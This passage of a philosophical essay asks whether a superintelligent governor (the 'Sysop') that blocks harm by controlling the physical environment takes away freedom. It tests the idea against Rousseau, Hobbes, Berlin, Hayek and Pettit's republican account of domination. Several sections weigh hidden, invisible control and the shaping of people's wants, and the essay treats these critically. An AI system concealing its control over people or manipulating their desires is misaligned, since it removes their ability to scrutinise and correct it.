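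Rousseau's longest example is harsher, and he presents it as something he did himself. For a few weeks he had charge of a spoiled boy who liked to demand a walk whenever his tutor was busy. One day Rousseau refused to go. The boy said he would go alone, and Rousseau told him to please himself. The footman, as instructed, said he was too busy to come along. In the street the boy heard people say that he must be a naughty child whose family had turned him out, and boys his own age made fun of him. A friend of Rousseau's, whom the boy had never met, followed him, spoke to him at the right moment and brought him home ashamed. On the stairs the boy met his father, who told him that the next time he went out alone he should take care never to come back.

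Rousseau had arranged all this beforehand, with the father's consent. He was pleased that he could get the boy to do everything he wanted without ordering or forbidding anything, and that the boy "always got his lesson from the thing itself". But the lesson came mostly from people following Rousseau's plan, so by Rousseau's own distinction the boy depended on persons throughout. The only reason the boy didn't resent this was that he didn't know about it. Rousseau avoided taking him for a walk later that day, in case he worked out that the adults had been playing with him.

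Hidden control also protects the person who exercises it from scrutiny. Rousseau says that children who live under orders study their masters for weak spots and use their wits to rescue their natural liberty from a tyrant. Emile has nothing to gain from finding his tutor's faults, so he won't look for them. Rousseau counts this as an advantage because fault-finding is a bad habit in a child, but in adults it is one of the main ways a governor's mistakes come to light. If the Sysop had designed a rule badly, people who felt no constraint would have little reason to investigate.

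The tutor's method can reasonably be defended, however, because small children are at the mercy of adults anyway and somebody has to decide what goes in the room. A tutor who arranges things has no more power than one who shouts orders, and he gives the boy fewer reasons to lie. Rousseau also limits the method to the young: "Use force with children and reason with men". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, the tutor becomes the grown pupil's trusted adviser.

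Someone could defend the Sysop in the same way. Adults would be about as helpless next to a superintelligence as Emile is next to his tutor, so the only question is how it uses the power it would have anyway. That would be a good reply once a superintelligence existed, but it is a poor reason to build one, because children are naturally helpless, while adults would be helpless only because someone had built it. Emile also eventually catches up with his tutor, but a superintelligence might stay ahead of everyone indefinitely.

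### What *The Social Contract* adds

Rousseau published his political theory in the same year as *Emile*. In *The Social Contract and Discourses*, he looks for a form of association that protects each member with the force of all, while letting him "still obey himself alone". He proposes that everyone hand over all their rights to the whole community. Since the terms are the same for all, nobody has an interest in making them burdensome. Each person, "in giving himself to all, gives himself to nobody", because he gains the same right over every other member that he gives up over himself.

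The general will, meaning the will of the citizens as a body for the common good, then directs the community through law. A law must come from all the citizens and apply to all of them. It deals with kinds of action, never with a named person. A command one man gives on his own authority isn't a law, whoever he is. A law can therefore forbid everyone to burn a hole in a neighbour's house, but it can't single out one owner and disable his laser.

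This gives Rousseau a way to deal with dependence on persons. He notoriously wrote that the community will force anyone who refuses to obey the general will "to be free". His reason is that this condition "secures him against all personal dependence". A man who can rely on the force of the whole community isn't at the mercy of his landlord or of the strongest man in the village. The citizen becomes "perfectly independent" of every other citizen and "very dependent on the city".

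(The citizens were men. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Rousseau made women subject to the state and gave them no voice in forming the general will. On his own account, then, the law left half the population dependent on the wills of others.)

In *Emile*, law becomes like a thing when it is inflexible. In *The Social Contract*, it does so when no particular person's will lies behind it. This second kind of law is much less rigid than gravity, because Rousseau holds that a people can always change their laws, even good ones, and that not even the social contract binds them. Only the citizens together can change the law, just as only the tutor could move the bronze wall that confined the boy.

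Rousseau also considered whether something wiser than the people could make their laws for them. He says that finding the best rules for a nation would take "a superior intelligence" that saw all human passions but felt none, and whose happiness did not depend on ours but who was still willing to care about ours. "It would take gods to give men laws." This is close to Yudkowsky's description of a friendly AI. The nearest human equivalent is Rousseau's legislator, who designs a people's institutions but has no power. He drafts the laws, but they bind nobody until the people freely vote for them. Rousseau's example is Lycurgus, who resigned the throne of Sparta before he gave it laws. Rousseau thought that whoever commands the laws should not also command men, or the laws would serve his passions. The Sysop, by contrast, both works out the rules and enforces them.

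Yudkowsky would say that an AI need not have passions of that kind. If he is right, this reason for separating the two roles fails, but Rousseau has another. A single will may agree with the general will today, but only by chance, and nothing guarantees that it will agree tomorrow. A people can say that it wants what one man wants now, but it cannot sensibly promise to want whatever he wants in future. If it promises simply to obey, it "dissolves itself" and stops being a people. Rousseau does allow silence to count as consent, provided the people are free to object.

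Rousseau acknowledged that each citizen of a large state has little say. In a state of ten thousand citizens, each has a ten-thousandth of the authority and is wholly subject to it. With a hundred thousand citizens, each is just as subject but has a tenth of the influence. He concluded, "The larger the State, the less the liberty". Each of the six billion people in Yudkowsky's scenario has a six-billionth of the Solar System, which is an enormous amount of matter, but the same share in making the rules would give them practically no influence.

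### Does it matter who made the law?

Commentators disagree about how much freedom, in Rousseau's theory, depends on citizens writing their own laws. Frederick Neuhouser (1993), in *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will*, argues that the general will secures freedom in two ways. It is a precondition of freedom because it provides the circumstances that people need in order to be free at all, which for Rousseau must include protection from personal dependence. It also embodies their freedom, because citizens who obey it are following their own wills. Neuhouser thinks that an interpretation which omits either role loses something essential. *Forced to Be Free*, an Epoché Magazine essay that draws on his article, quotes him as requiring that the general will serve the common good and also "be the will of the individuals whose behavior it governs". The essay objects that he still leaves out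 freedom from other people's opinions, which equal citizenship would restore by ending the competition for power.

On Neuhouser's reading, a designed environment could be an excellent precondition for freedom. If people cannot attack or enslave their neighbours, nobody has to please a neighbour to stay safe, and a Sysop would prevent such harm more reliably than any state has. But to be free, the inhabitants would also have to will the rules themselves, and it would not be enough for the rules to be good for them. Yudkowsky's later idea, that an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection, is meant to meet this requirement without a vote. Rousseau would not have accepted it, because he thought only a free vote could show whether anyone's proposal matched the general will.

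Luc Vincenti (2018), in *Soumission et liberté dans la philosophie de Rousseau*, distinguishes obedience, which people give to somebody's will, from submission, which they give to a law or to natural necessity. Obedience is incompatible with freedom, while submission is a condition of it. Vincenti concedes that a standard dictionary of the period barely distinguished the two words and that Rousseau doesn't use them consistently. On his reading, citizens are free primarily because no individual among them can influence the law that binds them, and only secondarily because they helped to make it. Vincenti contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view that the moral law commands people because they are, as rational beings, its authors.

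This reading is kinder to the tutor. According to Vincenti, the tutor sets personal authority aside by commanding through circumstances, and his "no" is like bronze so that the pupil won't try to influence his will. Vincenti also cites a 1767 letter in which Rousseau called for an absolute despotism and wished that the despot could be God. Vincenti takes the letter to express the same wish to put law above men and to model political laws on physical ones. Rousseau seems to have wanted a governor whom nobody can bribe, flatter or persuade, and a Sysop would come closer to that than any king.

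Vincenti does not go that far. He responds to the critic Émile Faguet, who objected, roughly, that it is odd to call people free because they are independent of one another when they became so by submitting to something stronger. Vincenti replies that an impersonal law is not good enough if it oppresses everyone equally. The law has to fit human nature and treat all members of the species as equals, and he thinks this leads back to everyone taking part in sovereign power. So uniform enforcement isn't enough to make an environment acceptable. A device that stopped everybody from ever leaving their home town would treat everyone alike and allow no exceptions, but it would still imprison them.

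Rousseau's sequel to *Emile* contains an awkward case for anyone who admires submission to necessity. The grown-up Emile is a slave. After stirring up a revolt he becomes an overseer, and he tells his owner that the slaves know how to bear the yoke of the necessity that has subjected them to him. Vincenti finds this outcome alarming and says that it goes against the spirit of Rousseau's work. It does, but the upbringing makes it easy to understand. A boy whose tutor taught him to treat whatever won't move as necessity may grow into a man who says the same of an owner. (Emile had at least organised a revolt first.)

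An owner is plainly a person, but people often depend on others less visibly, by depending on things that the others control. The philosopher David James, in a 2013 book on Rousseau, calls this dependence on other human beings "mediated by dependence on things". It allows some people to dominate others without meaning them harm. Sally Scholz, in *Rousseau and German Idealism*, a review of the book, doubts that Rousseau needs the extra category. Someone whom poverty has made a slave depends on the master, and she thinks it makes no difference that money comes between them. If she is right, the Sysop's subjects simply depend on the Sysop, even though matter comes between them. James would presumably agree that they depend on the Sysop, and on his account the Sysop's good intentions would not change that.

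### The tutor as manipulator

Many critics have judged the tutor more harshly than Vincenti does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both the tutor and the legislator as manipulating the desires of the people in their charge and giving them "the illusion of free choice without its substance". The charge against the legislator is based on how he gets people to accept his laws. Ordinary people cannot follow his reasons, and he may not use force, so he tells them that the laws come from the gods. They then submit to the laws of the state as they would to those of nature. The people do vote, but they have been deceived about where the laws came from.

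A tutor this wise would also need to have been well educated, presumably by an earlier tutor, who would have needed a good education too. A similar problem would arise with the first friendly AI, because the people who made it would have grown up in the ordinary way.

These critics needn't object to every designed environment. Keeping china out of a room manipulates nobody, and a laser that will not fire at houses leaves its owner free to want to fire at them. The tutor, however, tries to shape the boy's wants as well as his actions. This difference may not last if Rousseau is right that passions never arise "so long as they have no effect". People who grew up where nobody had ever managed to burn down a house might never think of trying, and in a generation or two the environment would have changed what people want, just as a drug in the water supply would.

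The critics have a clear objection to concealment. Yudkowsky's suggestion of an invisible interface is close to Rousseau's advice to let the pupil think he is master. The obvious remedy is to tell people who set the limits and that they could have been set differently, but then the governor can no longer count on the patience that Rousseau expected people to show towards necessity. For example, a child who learns that the cook decides how many cakes to bake will no longer accept "There is none left" as final.

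## Does a limit reduce freedom if no one imposed it?

Whether Rousseau is right that things do no harm to freedom depends on what freedom is. Many philosophers start with the simple definition that people are free when nothing stops them from acting. They call this negative freedom because it is the absence of obstacles. The definition leaves open which obstacles count, including whether a mountain reduces freedom in the same way as a locked gate.

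Suppose two people each aim a laser at a house ten kilometres away. The first laser fails because light spreads as it travels. An infrared beam that leaves a lens one centimetre wide is more than a metre wide when it arrives, so its power covers more than ten thousand times the area, and a beam that could cut through the wall at close range barely warms it. The second laser has a much larger lens and would have burned the house down, but a governor makes its light spread just as widely. Both people press the button and see an undamaged wall, and neither can tell from the wall whether anyone intervened.

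### Obstacles of any origin

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined liberty as "the absence of opposition", where opposition means external obstacles to motion. He applied the definition to objects as well as people, without considering who created the obstacles. Water lacks the liberty to spread when banks hold it in, just as prisoners lack the liberty to leave when walls hold them in.

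Hobbes does ask where the obstacle is. When a stone lies still, or sickness keeps a man in bed, the impediment is internal, and Hobbes says that they lack the power to move rather than the liberty. This test gives the same result for both laser owners. If a cliff or a screen put up by the governor blocked the beam, the owner would lack the liberty to burn the house. But if the light spreads out, nothing external stands in its way, and it seems more natural to say that both owners lack the power. Hobbes was thinking of solid bodies, so applying his test to a beam of light takes some guesswork. A governor could then avoid taking anyone's liberty by redesigning light instead of putting up screens, but it is hard to believe that this would matter to anybody's freedom.

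Hobbes also thinks, contrary to the usual view, that walls reduce freedom and laws do not. He thinks that people who act from fear still act freely. A man who throws his goods overboard to save the ship could have kept them, and a man who pays a debt only to stay out of prison could have refused. Laws are "artificial chains" that are easy to break but hold because breaking them is dangerous. A law against firing lasers at houses therefore leaves the owner at liberty to fire, while a wall in front of the laser does not.

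According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Hillel Steiner holds that people are unfree to do something only if others make it physically impossible, so threats don't make anyone unfree. This seems to imply that criminal law takes no freedom from those who obey it. Ian Carter's solution is to count combinations of actions. Suppose the owner of a laser can fire it or not on Monday, and can travel or not on Tuesday, which makes four combinations. If the police always arrest anyone who fires, the law removes one combination, firing and then travelling, and leaves three. If the laser can't fire, both combinations that include firing are removed, leaving two.

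By this count, built-in prevention takes more freedom from the owner than even a perfectly enforced law would. Built-in prevention may still leave more freedom overall, because when a law fails to deter someone, the neighbour loses a house and everything they could have done in it.

### Does somebody have to mean it?

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people lack political liberty only when other human beings prevent them from reaching a goal. He thought it would be eccentric to call himself coerced because he couldn't jump ten feet in the air or understand the darker pages of Hegel, since coercion requires "the deliberate interference of other human beings". On this view, the first laser owner loses no freedom, but the second does.

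Berlin applies the same reasoning to poverty. A man who can't afford bread is no more able to eat it than if the law forbade him to. If his poverty were like a disease, Berlin wouldn't call it a lack of freedom. The man would see it as one only if he thought other people had arranged things so that he stays poor. Calling him unfree therefore depends on a theory about what causes poverty, so people who disagree about the causes will disagree about his freedom. Similarly, the laser owners would need to know why the light spread to judge whether they were unfree.

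Berlin isn't consistent about intention. He first requires deliberate interference, but then writes that the criterion of oppression is the part a person believes others play in frustrating his wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so". This also makes oppression depend on what the person believes, which can't be quite right as a test of whether someone is free. An owner who has never heard of the governor wouldn't feel oppressed, but the governor would still have stopped the laser.

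Whether a limit was intended matters because rules have side effects. A governor thinking only about arson may stop someone from using a laser to cut a family out of a burning house. If only deliberate interference reduces freedom, it is unclear whether the rescuer has lost any.

David Miller (1983), in *Constraints on freedom*, proposed a different test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an obstacle makes someone unfree if the agent who created it is morally responsible for the person's inability. By this test, the rescuer is unfree because the governor chose the rule and could have thought about fires. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, also defends the responsibility view, arguing that it best captures how freedom relates to respect. A dictator might divert a river to supply his fountains without thinking about the farmers downstream. He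 doesn't intend to stop them from growing crops, but most people would say he has treated them with contempt and taken away their freedom to farm.

The drawback of Miller's test is that people have to agree about morality before they can agree about who is free. Suppose smoke from a farmer's bonfire scatters a laser beam. On Miller's view, the farmer has made the laser's owner unfree only if the farmer is responsible for where the smoke goes, and people could disagree about that.

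Carter and another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, avoid the argument by asking only what caused the inability. The farmer's fire stopped the laser, so on their view the farmer made the owner unfree, whatever the farmer meant or ought to have done. This doesn't mean the farmer did anything wrong. The causal view has the advantage of letting people settle who is free before they argue about blame.

Times Higher Education's *You have every right to get angry* (2004), a review of Kramer's book *The Quality of Freedom*, quotes his exact definitions. A person is free to do something if and only if able to do it. A person is unfree to do it if two conditions hold:

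- the person would be able to do it if other people weren't preventing it;
- other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, do prevent it, whether or not the person ever tries.

This leaves a gap between free and unfree. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) calls the cases in this gap "mere inabilities" and says there are infinitely many, since most of the ways people fall short of omnipotence are natural. The first laser owner is therefore neither free nor unfree to burn the house. Carter and Steiner recognise no such gap, so on their view the first owner is free to burn the house but unable to do it.

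The phrase "whether or not the person ever tries" causes trouble for Yudkowsky's percentage measure of freedom, on which someone who never attacks anybody scores 100%. By Kramer's definition that person is still unfree to fire the laser, because the Sysop would stop it. (Whether a power that nobody is disposed to use also takes away freedom is a separate dispute, in which Carter and Kramer think the danger depends on how likely its use is.)

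The first condition also has an odd result. If a governor forbade people to travel faster than light, nobody would become less free, because nobody could have done it anyway. That seems right for light speed, but some philosophers think a limit can matter even to people who couldn't do what it forbids. A man who can't walk may reasonably resent a rule that bars him from a mountain path, because the rule is disrespectful even though it doesn't change where he can go.

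None of these writers was discussing superintelligences. Berlin can't have meant to put the Sysop in the same category as the weather, though his wording, taken literally, would do so because the Sysop isn't human. People presumably matter in his account because they act for reasons and could have acted otherwise, which is also true of the Sysop. Even in Worley's version, where the underlying system has no conscious mind, someone would have built it, and on the causal view the builders' work would make people unfree.

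### How much freedom would the governor take?

These theories imply that the second owner loses some freedom, but perhaps not very much. Berlin says that the extent of someone's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open, how easy they are, how much they matter to that person's life, how far deliberate human acts open or close them, and how society values them. He doubts that anyone can measure these precisely. But burning down a distant house is only one of an enormous number of possibilities, and it matters to few people's lives.

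Berlin also thought that negative freedom has little to do with who governs. A "liberal-minded despot" could leave people more of it than a democracy does. Hobbes made the same point about Lucca, which had "Libertas" written on its turrets. He denied that anyone there had more liberty than people in Constantinople under the Ottoman sultan. A Sysop that blocked very few actions could therefore leave people more negative freedom than any existing state.

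A limit that no one imposed would still take away some freedom. Berlin accepted that the law must restrain some people to protect others, since "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". But he objected to those who sacrifice freedom for another good and then claim that no freedom was lost. That objection fairly applies to Atkins's promise that everyone under the Sysop would be absolutely free except to mess with people who didn't want it. Atkins could have said instead that the exception was worth the loss of freedom.

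### Hayek's comparison of laws with natural obstacles

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) offers more to a defender of the Sysop. Hayek defined freedom as the absence of coercion, and coercion as threatening people with harm to make them serve someone else's purposes. People under coercion still choose, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that the choice he wants is the least painful. Someone can therefore do great harm without coercing anybody. If a man's actions ruin a family but he isn't trying to make them do anything in particular, Hayek says his actions affect their freedom no differently than a fire or a flood would.

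Hayek's case for laws starts from people's need to plan. He objects to coercion because it stops people from using their own knowledge for their own aims. To use it, they need to predict what will happen. Nature is often unpredictable, but it doesn't frustrate people maliciously. A law that everyone knows in advance is more predictable than most of nature. Hayek sees little difference between knowing that a bonfire on the living-room floor will burn the house down and knowing that setting fire to a neighbour's house leads to jail. Anyone who knows both facts can avoid both outcomes, and so need never experience the state's force.

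A law also leaves more decisions to the person who obeys it than a command does. Hayek imagines a tribal chief who dictates every detail of what his subordinates do, so that they become mere tools and all their work serves his ends. A general rule only sets conditions that people's actions must meet, so they can still pursue their own ends.

A general law doesn't single anyone out. The lawgiver doesn't know which cases will arise, and the judge has no choice about how to decide them, so no one's will is directed at the person whom the law stops. Hayek concludes that people who obey such laws "are not subject to another man's will and are therefore free". Where the state does need particular people to act, as with jury service, he wants it to choose them by lot, so that the duty resembles an "act of God" rather than an official's decision.

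In an earlier book, *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had accepted that every law restricts freedom to some extent, because it changes the means that people may use. The advantage of known rules was that people could rely on the government not to frustrate their efforts deliberately. This more modest claim is easier to defend. People are much better off when they know where a limit will be and can plan around it, but it still restricts what they can do.

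Built-in prevention meets some of Hayek's conditions better than a law does. It makes no threats, and removing one option from the second owner doesn't steer him towards any particular alternative. But Lessig observed that architecture also affects people who don't know about it, and an owner who discovers a limit only when the laser fails can't have planned around it. *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), the Institute of Economic Affairs' summary of the later book, describes manipulating people's environment, such as by withholding vital information, as an insidious form of coercion. A governor relying on Hayek would therefore have to publish the rules, and couldn't follow Yudkowsky's suggestion of hiding them from people who dislike visible interference.

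The Sysop would have more difficulty meeting the condition that the lawgiver doesn't know whom a rule will affect, because a superintelligence might know exactly whom each rule would stop, and when. It could write a perfectly general rule about lasers of a certain size on hills of a certain height, knowing that only one person owned such a laser. Human legislatures can do this too, but they have to look for the information, which the Sysop would presumably already have.

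The Sysop would also be the only supplier of nearly everything. Hayek describes a desert settlement where all the wells but one dry up, so everyone must do whatever the owner of the last one demands. He calls this a clear case of coercion, although elsewhere he is reluctant to accuse monopolists of it. His remedy is to make such owners treat all their customers alike, which a Sysop could easily do. But he also thought freedom requires many independent owners, so that no one depends on a single person for the means to carry out a plan. Everyone would own a share of the Solar System, but they could use it only by making requests to the Sysop.

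### When a general rule is oppressive

The usual objection to Hayek is that a rule can be general and still be terrible. Suppose a religious sect takes control of the environment and makes every machine stop working on Sundays. The rule names nobody, applies to the sect's own members, and is known to everyone, so people can plan around it by cooking on Saturday. But over sixty years of adult life, those who consider Sunday an ordinary day would lose the use of machines for a total of more than eight years because of a belief they don't share. Hospital ventilators would stop too, whereas if the rule were only a law, a nurse could break it by switching one on and defend the decision later.

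Hayek raises this objection himself, and his example is also a fanatical religious group. He replies that when a general rule binds the people who make it and nobody can grant exceptions, "little that anybody may reasonably wish to do is likely to be prohibited". He thinks religion is almost the only ground on which governments have enforced seriously restrictive rules against everyone. Even then, he finds a rule like the Scottish Sabbath irksome but fairly harmless compared with what people impose on minorities. He adds that the prohibition of alcohol was practicable only because the government could make exceptions.

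Hayek's argument has considerable force, because legislators who have to live under a rule have a reason to keep it bearable. But it shows only that oppressive general rules are uncommon, which doesn't help someone living under one. His safeguard also works only if whoever makes the rules wants roughly the same things as everyone else. The sect's members give up nothing by stopping their machines on Sundays, and a superintelligence with no interest in dancing would give up nothing by making it impossible.

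Hayek's remarks on military service show that, even for him, whether a rule preserves freedom depends on its content as well as on how general and predictable it is. He accepts a fixed period of conscription, because people can foresee it and plan their lives around it, but says that a lifelong conscript could never be free. Yet a government could also announce lifelong conscription well in advance and apply it equally to everybody.

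### The two lasers compared

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. A. Cohen, Amartya Sen and others treat every inability as a lack of freedom, whatever its cause. They do so mainly because they see no principled basis for distinguishing being unfree from being merely unable, and they suspect that the distinction serves to make some people's disadvantages look less important. On this view, the Sysop would take away the freedom to burn houses but add a vast amount of freedom elsewhere, since it would let people do things that were physically impossible for them before.

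The seventeenth-century liberal John Locke thought that whether a limit reduces freedom depends on what it prevents. He distinguished liberty from licence, and thought that a limit which "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. If freedom includes only what people may rightly do, nobody loses freedom when a laser won't burn a house. This resembles Yudkowsky's challenge to name something that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would prevent. An awkward consequence of defining freedom this way is that a justly imprisoned murderer is as free in his cell as he was outside.

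The table shows whether each owner loses freedom because the light spreads.

| Theory | Laser that fails because of optics | Laser that fails because of a governor | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | No, the owner lacks only power | No, though a screen would take liberty | Where the obstacle is |
| Berlin | No | Yes | Whether people interfered |
| Miller | No | Yes, if the governor is responsible | Who is morally responsible |
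| Carter | No, the owner is free but unable | Yes | Whether others caused it |
| Kramer | No, the owner is neither free nor unfree | Yes | Whether others caused it |
| Hayek | No | No, if the rule is known and general and picks nobody out | Whether it subjects the owner to someone's will |
| Cohen and Sen | Yes | Yes | Whether the owner is able to do it |
| Locke | No | No | Whether the act is one people may rightly do |

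Yudkowsky asked what difference it makes, except to human psychology, whether a mind or the laws of nature prevent a violation. For Berlin, Miller, Carter and Kramer, it affects whether anyone has taken away the owner's freedom, which depends on what the governor did and not on how the owner feels. The owner can't tell which is the case by looking at the wall, just as someone trapped in a room can't tell from the door handle whether the lock has jammed or a jailer has turned the key.

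The ability theorists agree with Yudkowsky that the two cases are alike, but only because they think physics makes people unfree too. Hayek offers the most support to a governor who wants to appeal to the resemblance, but he would first want to know how the governor had made the rule and whether people knew about it.

### Obstacles that a governor leaves in place

The first laser's failure is also hard to call natural, because the Sysop could give its owner a bigger lens. Berlin, in *What is political liberty?*, explains that people don't usually treat natural obstacles as matters of political principle, because politics is about what human beings deliberately arrange. This makes sense as long as nobody can do anything about the obstacle.

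Philosophers disagree about a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a snowdrift blocks someone's front door, and a passer-by who could easily clear it walks on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Steiner and Kramer among those who say the passer-by hasn't made anyone unfree. Miller and others say that failing to remove an obstacle can make someone unfree, particularly when the person who fails to remove it is responsible or could have removed it easily.

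The Sysop would run nearly all the matter in the Solar System, so it could easily remove most obstacles. If failing to remove an obstacle counts as restricting freedom, illness, old age and bad weather would no longer be purely natural limits, since each would continue only because the Sysop had decided not to intervene. The refusal of the bigger lens would also be its decision, though it would have an excellent reason. Steiner and Kramer can still say that it has taken nothing from the first owner. They would also have to say that it took nothing from someone it let die of a disease it could cure in a second, though they could condemn that for other reasons.

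## Is a ruler who acts only through the environment still a master?

Berlin and Miller judge a governor by what it does to people, and Hayek judges it by how it makes its rules. Neither approach addresses Worley's complaint that the Sysop would have the final say over everything he did. The philosophers who take this complaint most seriously call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic and not any modern party. They hold that people with a master are unfree, however well the master behaves.

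### The kindly master

The standard republican example is a slave whose kind master never beats him, gives him no orders and lets him go wherever he likes. By Berlin's definition the slave seems to be free, because nobody interferes with him. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that he isn't, because he can do as he likes only while the master's goodwill lasts. Berlin pictured freedom as a set of open doors, and Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them but happens not to want to.

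Pettit's modern examples are a husband whose country gives him legal powers over his wife, and an employer who can fire anyone at will. In the online magazine Persuasion, he uses the example of the British Parliament in the 1760s, which repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, while declaring that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists kept complaining even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

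Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A landlord who has to persuade a court before evicting anyone dominates tenants less than one who can change the locks tonight.

A flood or a mountain can't be a master because it has no will, but Pettit thinks natural obstacles still affect freedom. In *On the People's Terms*, he says that they "vitiate" a person's freedom, whereas someone who controls the person's choice "invades" it. Nature can leave people with few choices in which to enjoy their freedom, but only another agent can make them unfree in a choice they have. Pettit made the same distinction in his earlier book, *Republicanism*, with the words "condition" and "compromise".

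*Freedom as non-domination*, the first chapter of Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2013), uses the example of posting a letter, which is an option only if the post is working. A storm that closes the post office stops the letter but doesn't give the writer a master. A postmaster who can hold back any letter at will is the writer's master, even if every letter arrives. The two lasers differ in the same way. In Pettit's terms, optics "vitiates" the first owner's freedom, because it limits the owner without imposing anyone's will, while the governor "invades" the second owner's freedom by imposing someone else's will.

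Not every power makes its holder a master. A judge can send people to prison, but few would say that a judge bound by law owns them. Republicans usually call the objectionable kind of power "arbitrary", and they disagree about what that means. Frank Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, describes domination as dependence on arbitrary power, and he considers power arbitrary to the extent that nothing constrains it. Pettit at first thought power was arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to serve the interests of the people under it. He later came to think that those people have to control it themselves.

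Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this later view with an example. Someone who wants to drink less gives the key to their drinks cabinet to a friend, who promises to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over at once, that is interference, but on the drinker's own terms. If the friend instead keeps the key out of a private conviction that drink is bad for people, the friend has become a well-meaning master.

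### The charge against the governor

A republican could bring the following charge against the Sysop, or against any governor that works only through the environment:

1. Anyone who has an uncontrolled power to interfere with people dominates them.
2. Removing an option by changing the environment is interference.
3. The governor can change the environment at will, and the people who live in it don't control the governor.
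4. So the governor dominates them, even if it only ever stops them from doing harm.

The argument does not depend on how the governor behaves, so Atkins's assurance that people under the Sysop could do anything except mess with the unwilling does not rebut it. Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject one of the first three claims.

### Does an unused power matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the first claim. They think an unused power matters only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter's argument that people under domination are less free in the ordinary negative sense, because "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater" than it would otherwise be. If he is right, republicans have noticed a real loss of freedom but don't need a new theory to explain it. Carter's method of counting combinations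 of actions also helps explain the loss. A slave who has to flatter his master can perhaps insult him on Monday or travel on Tuesday, but not both.

The dispute is sharpest when a master is very reliable. Suppose a kind master has a 1% chance each year of stopping his slave from leaving town, while a free citizen has a 5% chance each year of meeting robbers who would stop him. Over ten years, the slave has about a 90% chance of never being stopped, and the citizen about 60%. Carter and Kramer seem committed to saying that the slave is freer to leave town. They can reply that real masters are nothing like this. Carter offers his claim about probability as an empirical fact, other things being equal, and it is very plausible for human masters.

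The Sysop, however, might be that reliable. If Yudkowsky was right about friendly AI, the chance that it would stop a harmless action is close to zero, and it would also remove most of the danger people pose to each other. On the probability view, its subjects might be freer than anyone has ever been, although its power over them would be practically unlimited.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers by distinguishing a situation where somebody might someday gain the power to interfere with you from one where somebody already has it. Both give you a reason to worry, which grows with the probability of interference. But in the second, you can also complain that you are under someone's power now, however unlikely they are to interfere.

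Pettit also argues that if only the probability of interference mattered, a slave could make himself freer by charming his master into a good mood. Pettit thinks this is absurd, and Simpson quotes him as saying that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". A slave who does this has only adapted to having a master.

This is convincing about human masters, but the Sysop can't be charmed, so people would have no more reason to flatter it than to flatter the bronze wall in *Emile*. Pettit suggests that free people are those who can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and deference to the Sysop would be pointless. Fear is harder to dismiss, since nobody could do anything if the Sysop went wrong, but how much reason there is for fear depends on how likely that is. The remaining complaint is that living at the mercy of another's will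 is bad even when that will is completely reliable. Worley thought so and Atkins didn't, and it is hard to see what argument would change either one's mind.

Pettit's position also has a problem, which Simpson illustrates with a story about a village well in India. A young Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste system, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager could stop him, but several together could. In the past they might have killed him. Now every villager rejects caste, and he draws his water without thinking about danger. Simpson argues that on Pettit's principles the villagers still dominate him, because only their consciences hold them back. By this standard nobody has ever been free, since everyone lives among people who could gang up on them.

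Pettit denies that the villagers have such a power. He thinks a group dominates someone only if its members know that the others would back them up, as when each customer in a café full of hostile racists is sure of the others' support. No such group exists in Simpson's village, though one could form.

The Sysop would end ganging up altogether. If Simpson is right, people already live under a great many potential masters, and the Sysop would replace them all with one, which might well be an improvement. If Pettit is right, the Dalit at the well has no master among his neighbours, and the Sysop would become his master.

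### Does a rule for everyone interfere with anyone?

The claim that changing the environment counts as interference seems easy to defend. Pettit's definition of interference includes removing, worsening or misrepresenting an option, none of which requires physical contact. He mentions agenda-setting as a way of removing an option. A committee chairman who keeps a proposal off the agenda removes it as effectively as one who locks its supporters out of the room.

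Hayek would object that a rule which is the same for everyone isn't directed at anyone. Pettit would probably disagree, because he holds that a hindrance reduces the freedom of a choice even if it is morally right, lawful or welcome. General laws therefore interfere with people, and they avoid being domination only if the people control them. Uniformity gives some protection, because a ruler who has to treat everyone alike can't punish one critic by cutting off his water, but a ruler who can cut off the whole town's water still has power over each person in it.

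If someone is born under the governor and lasers have never burned houses in their lifetime, it is odd to say that the governor removed the option, because that person never had it. Pettit could reply that the governor keeps the option from existing, and that someone born into slavery has never had anything removed either.

A better objection is that some choices matter more than others. Pettit allows that power over a trivial choice may not be worth much complaint. Someone dominates a person, rather than just a single choice, when they have power over that person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Taking whatever one likes and burning down other people's houses aren't basic liberties, because if one person does these things, others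 can't.

A governor that could stop arson and nothing else would threaten nobody's basic liberties. A part inside every laser that shuts it off when it points at a house might be annoying, and might one day prevent a rescue, but it would be strange to call the person who installed it a master. The Sysop is a master because its ability to stop the laser is part of an ability to stop anything made of matter, including a front door, a telephone or a printing press. A ruler has quite a good defence if it is able to stop only harm, but on Pettit's view, merely choosing to stop only harm is no defence.

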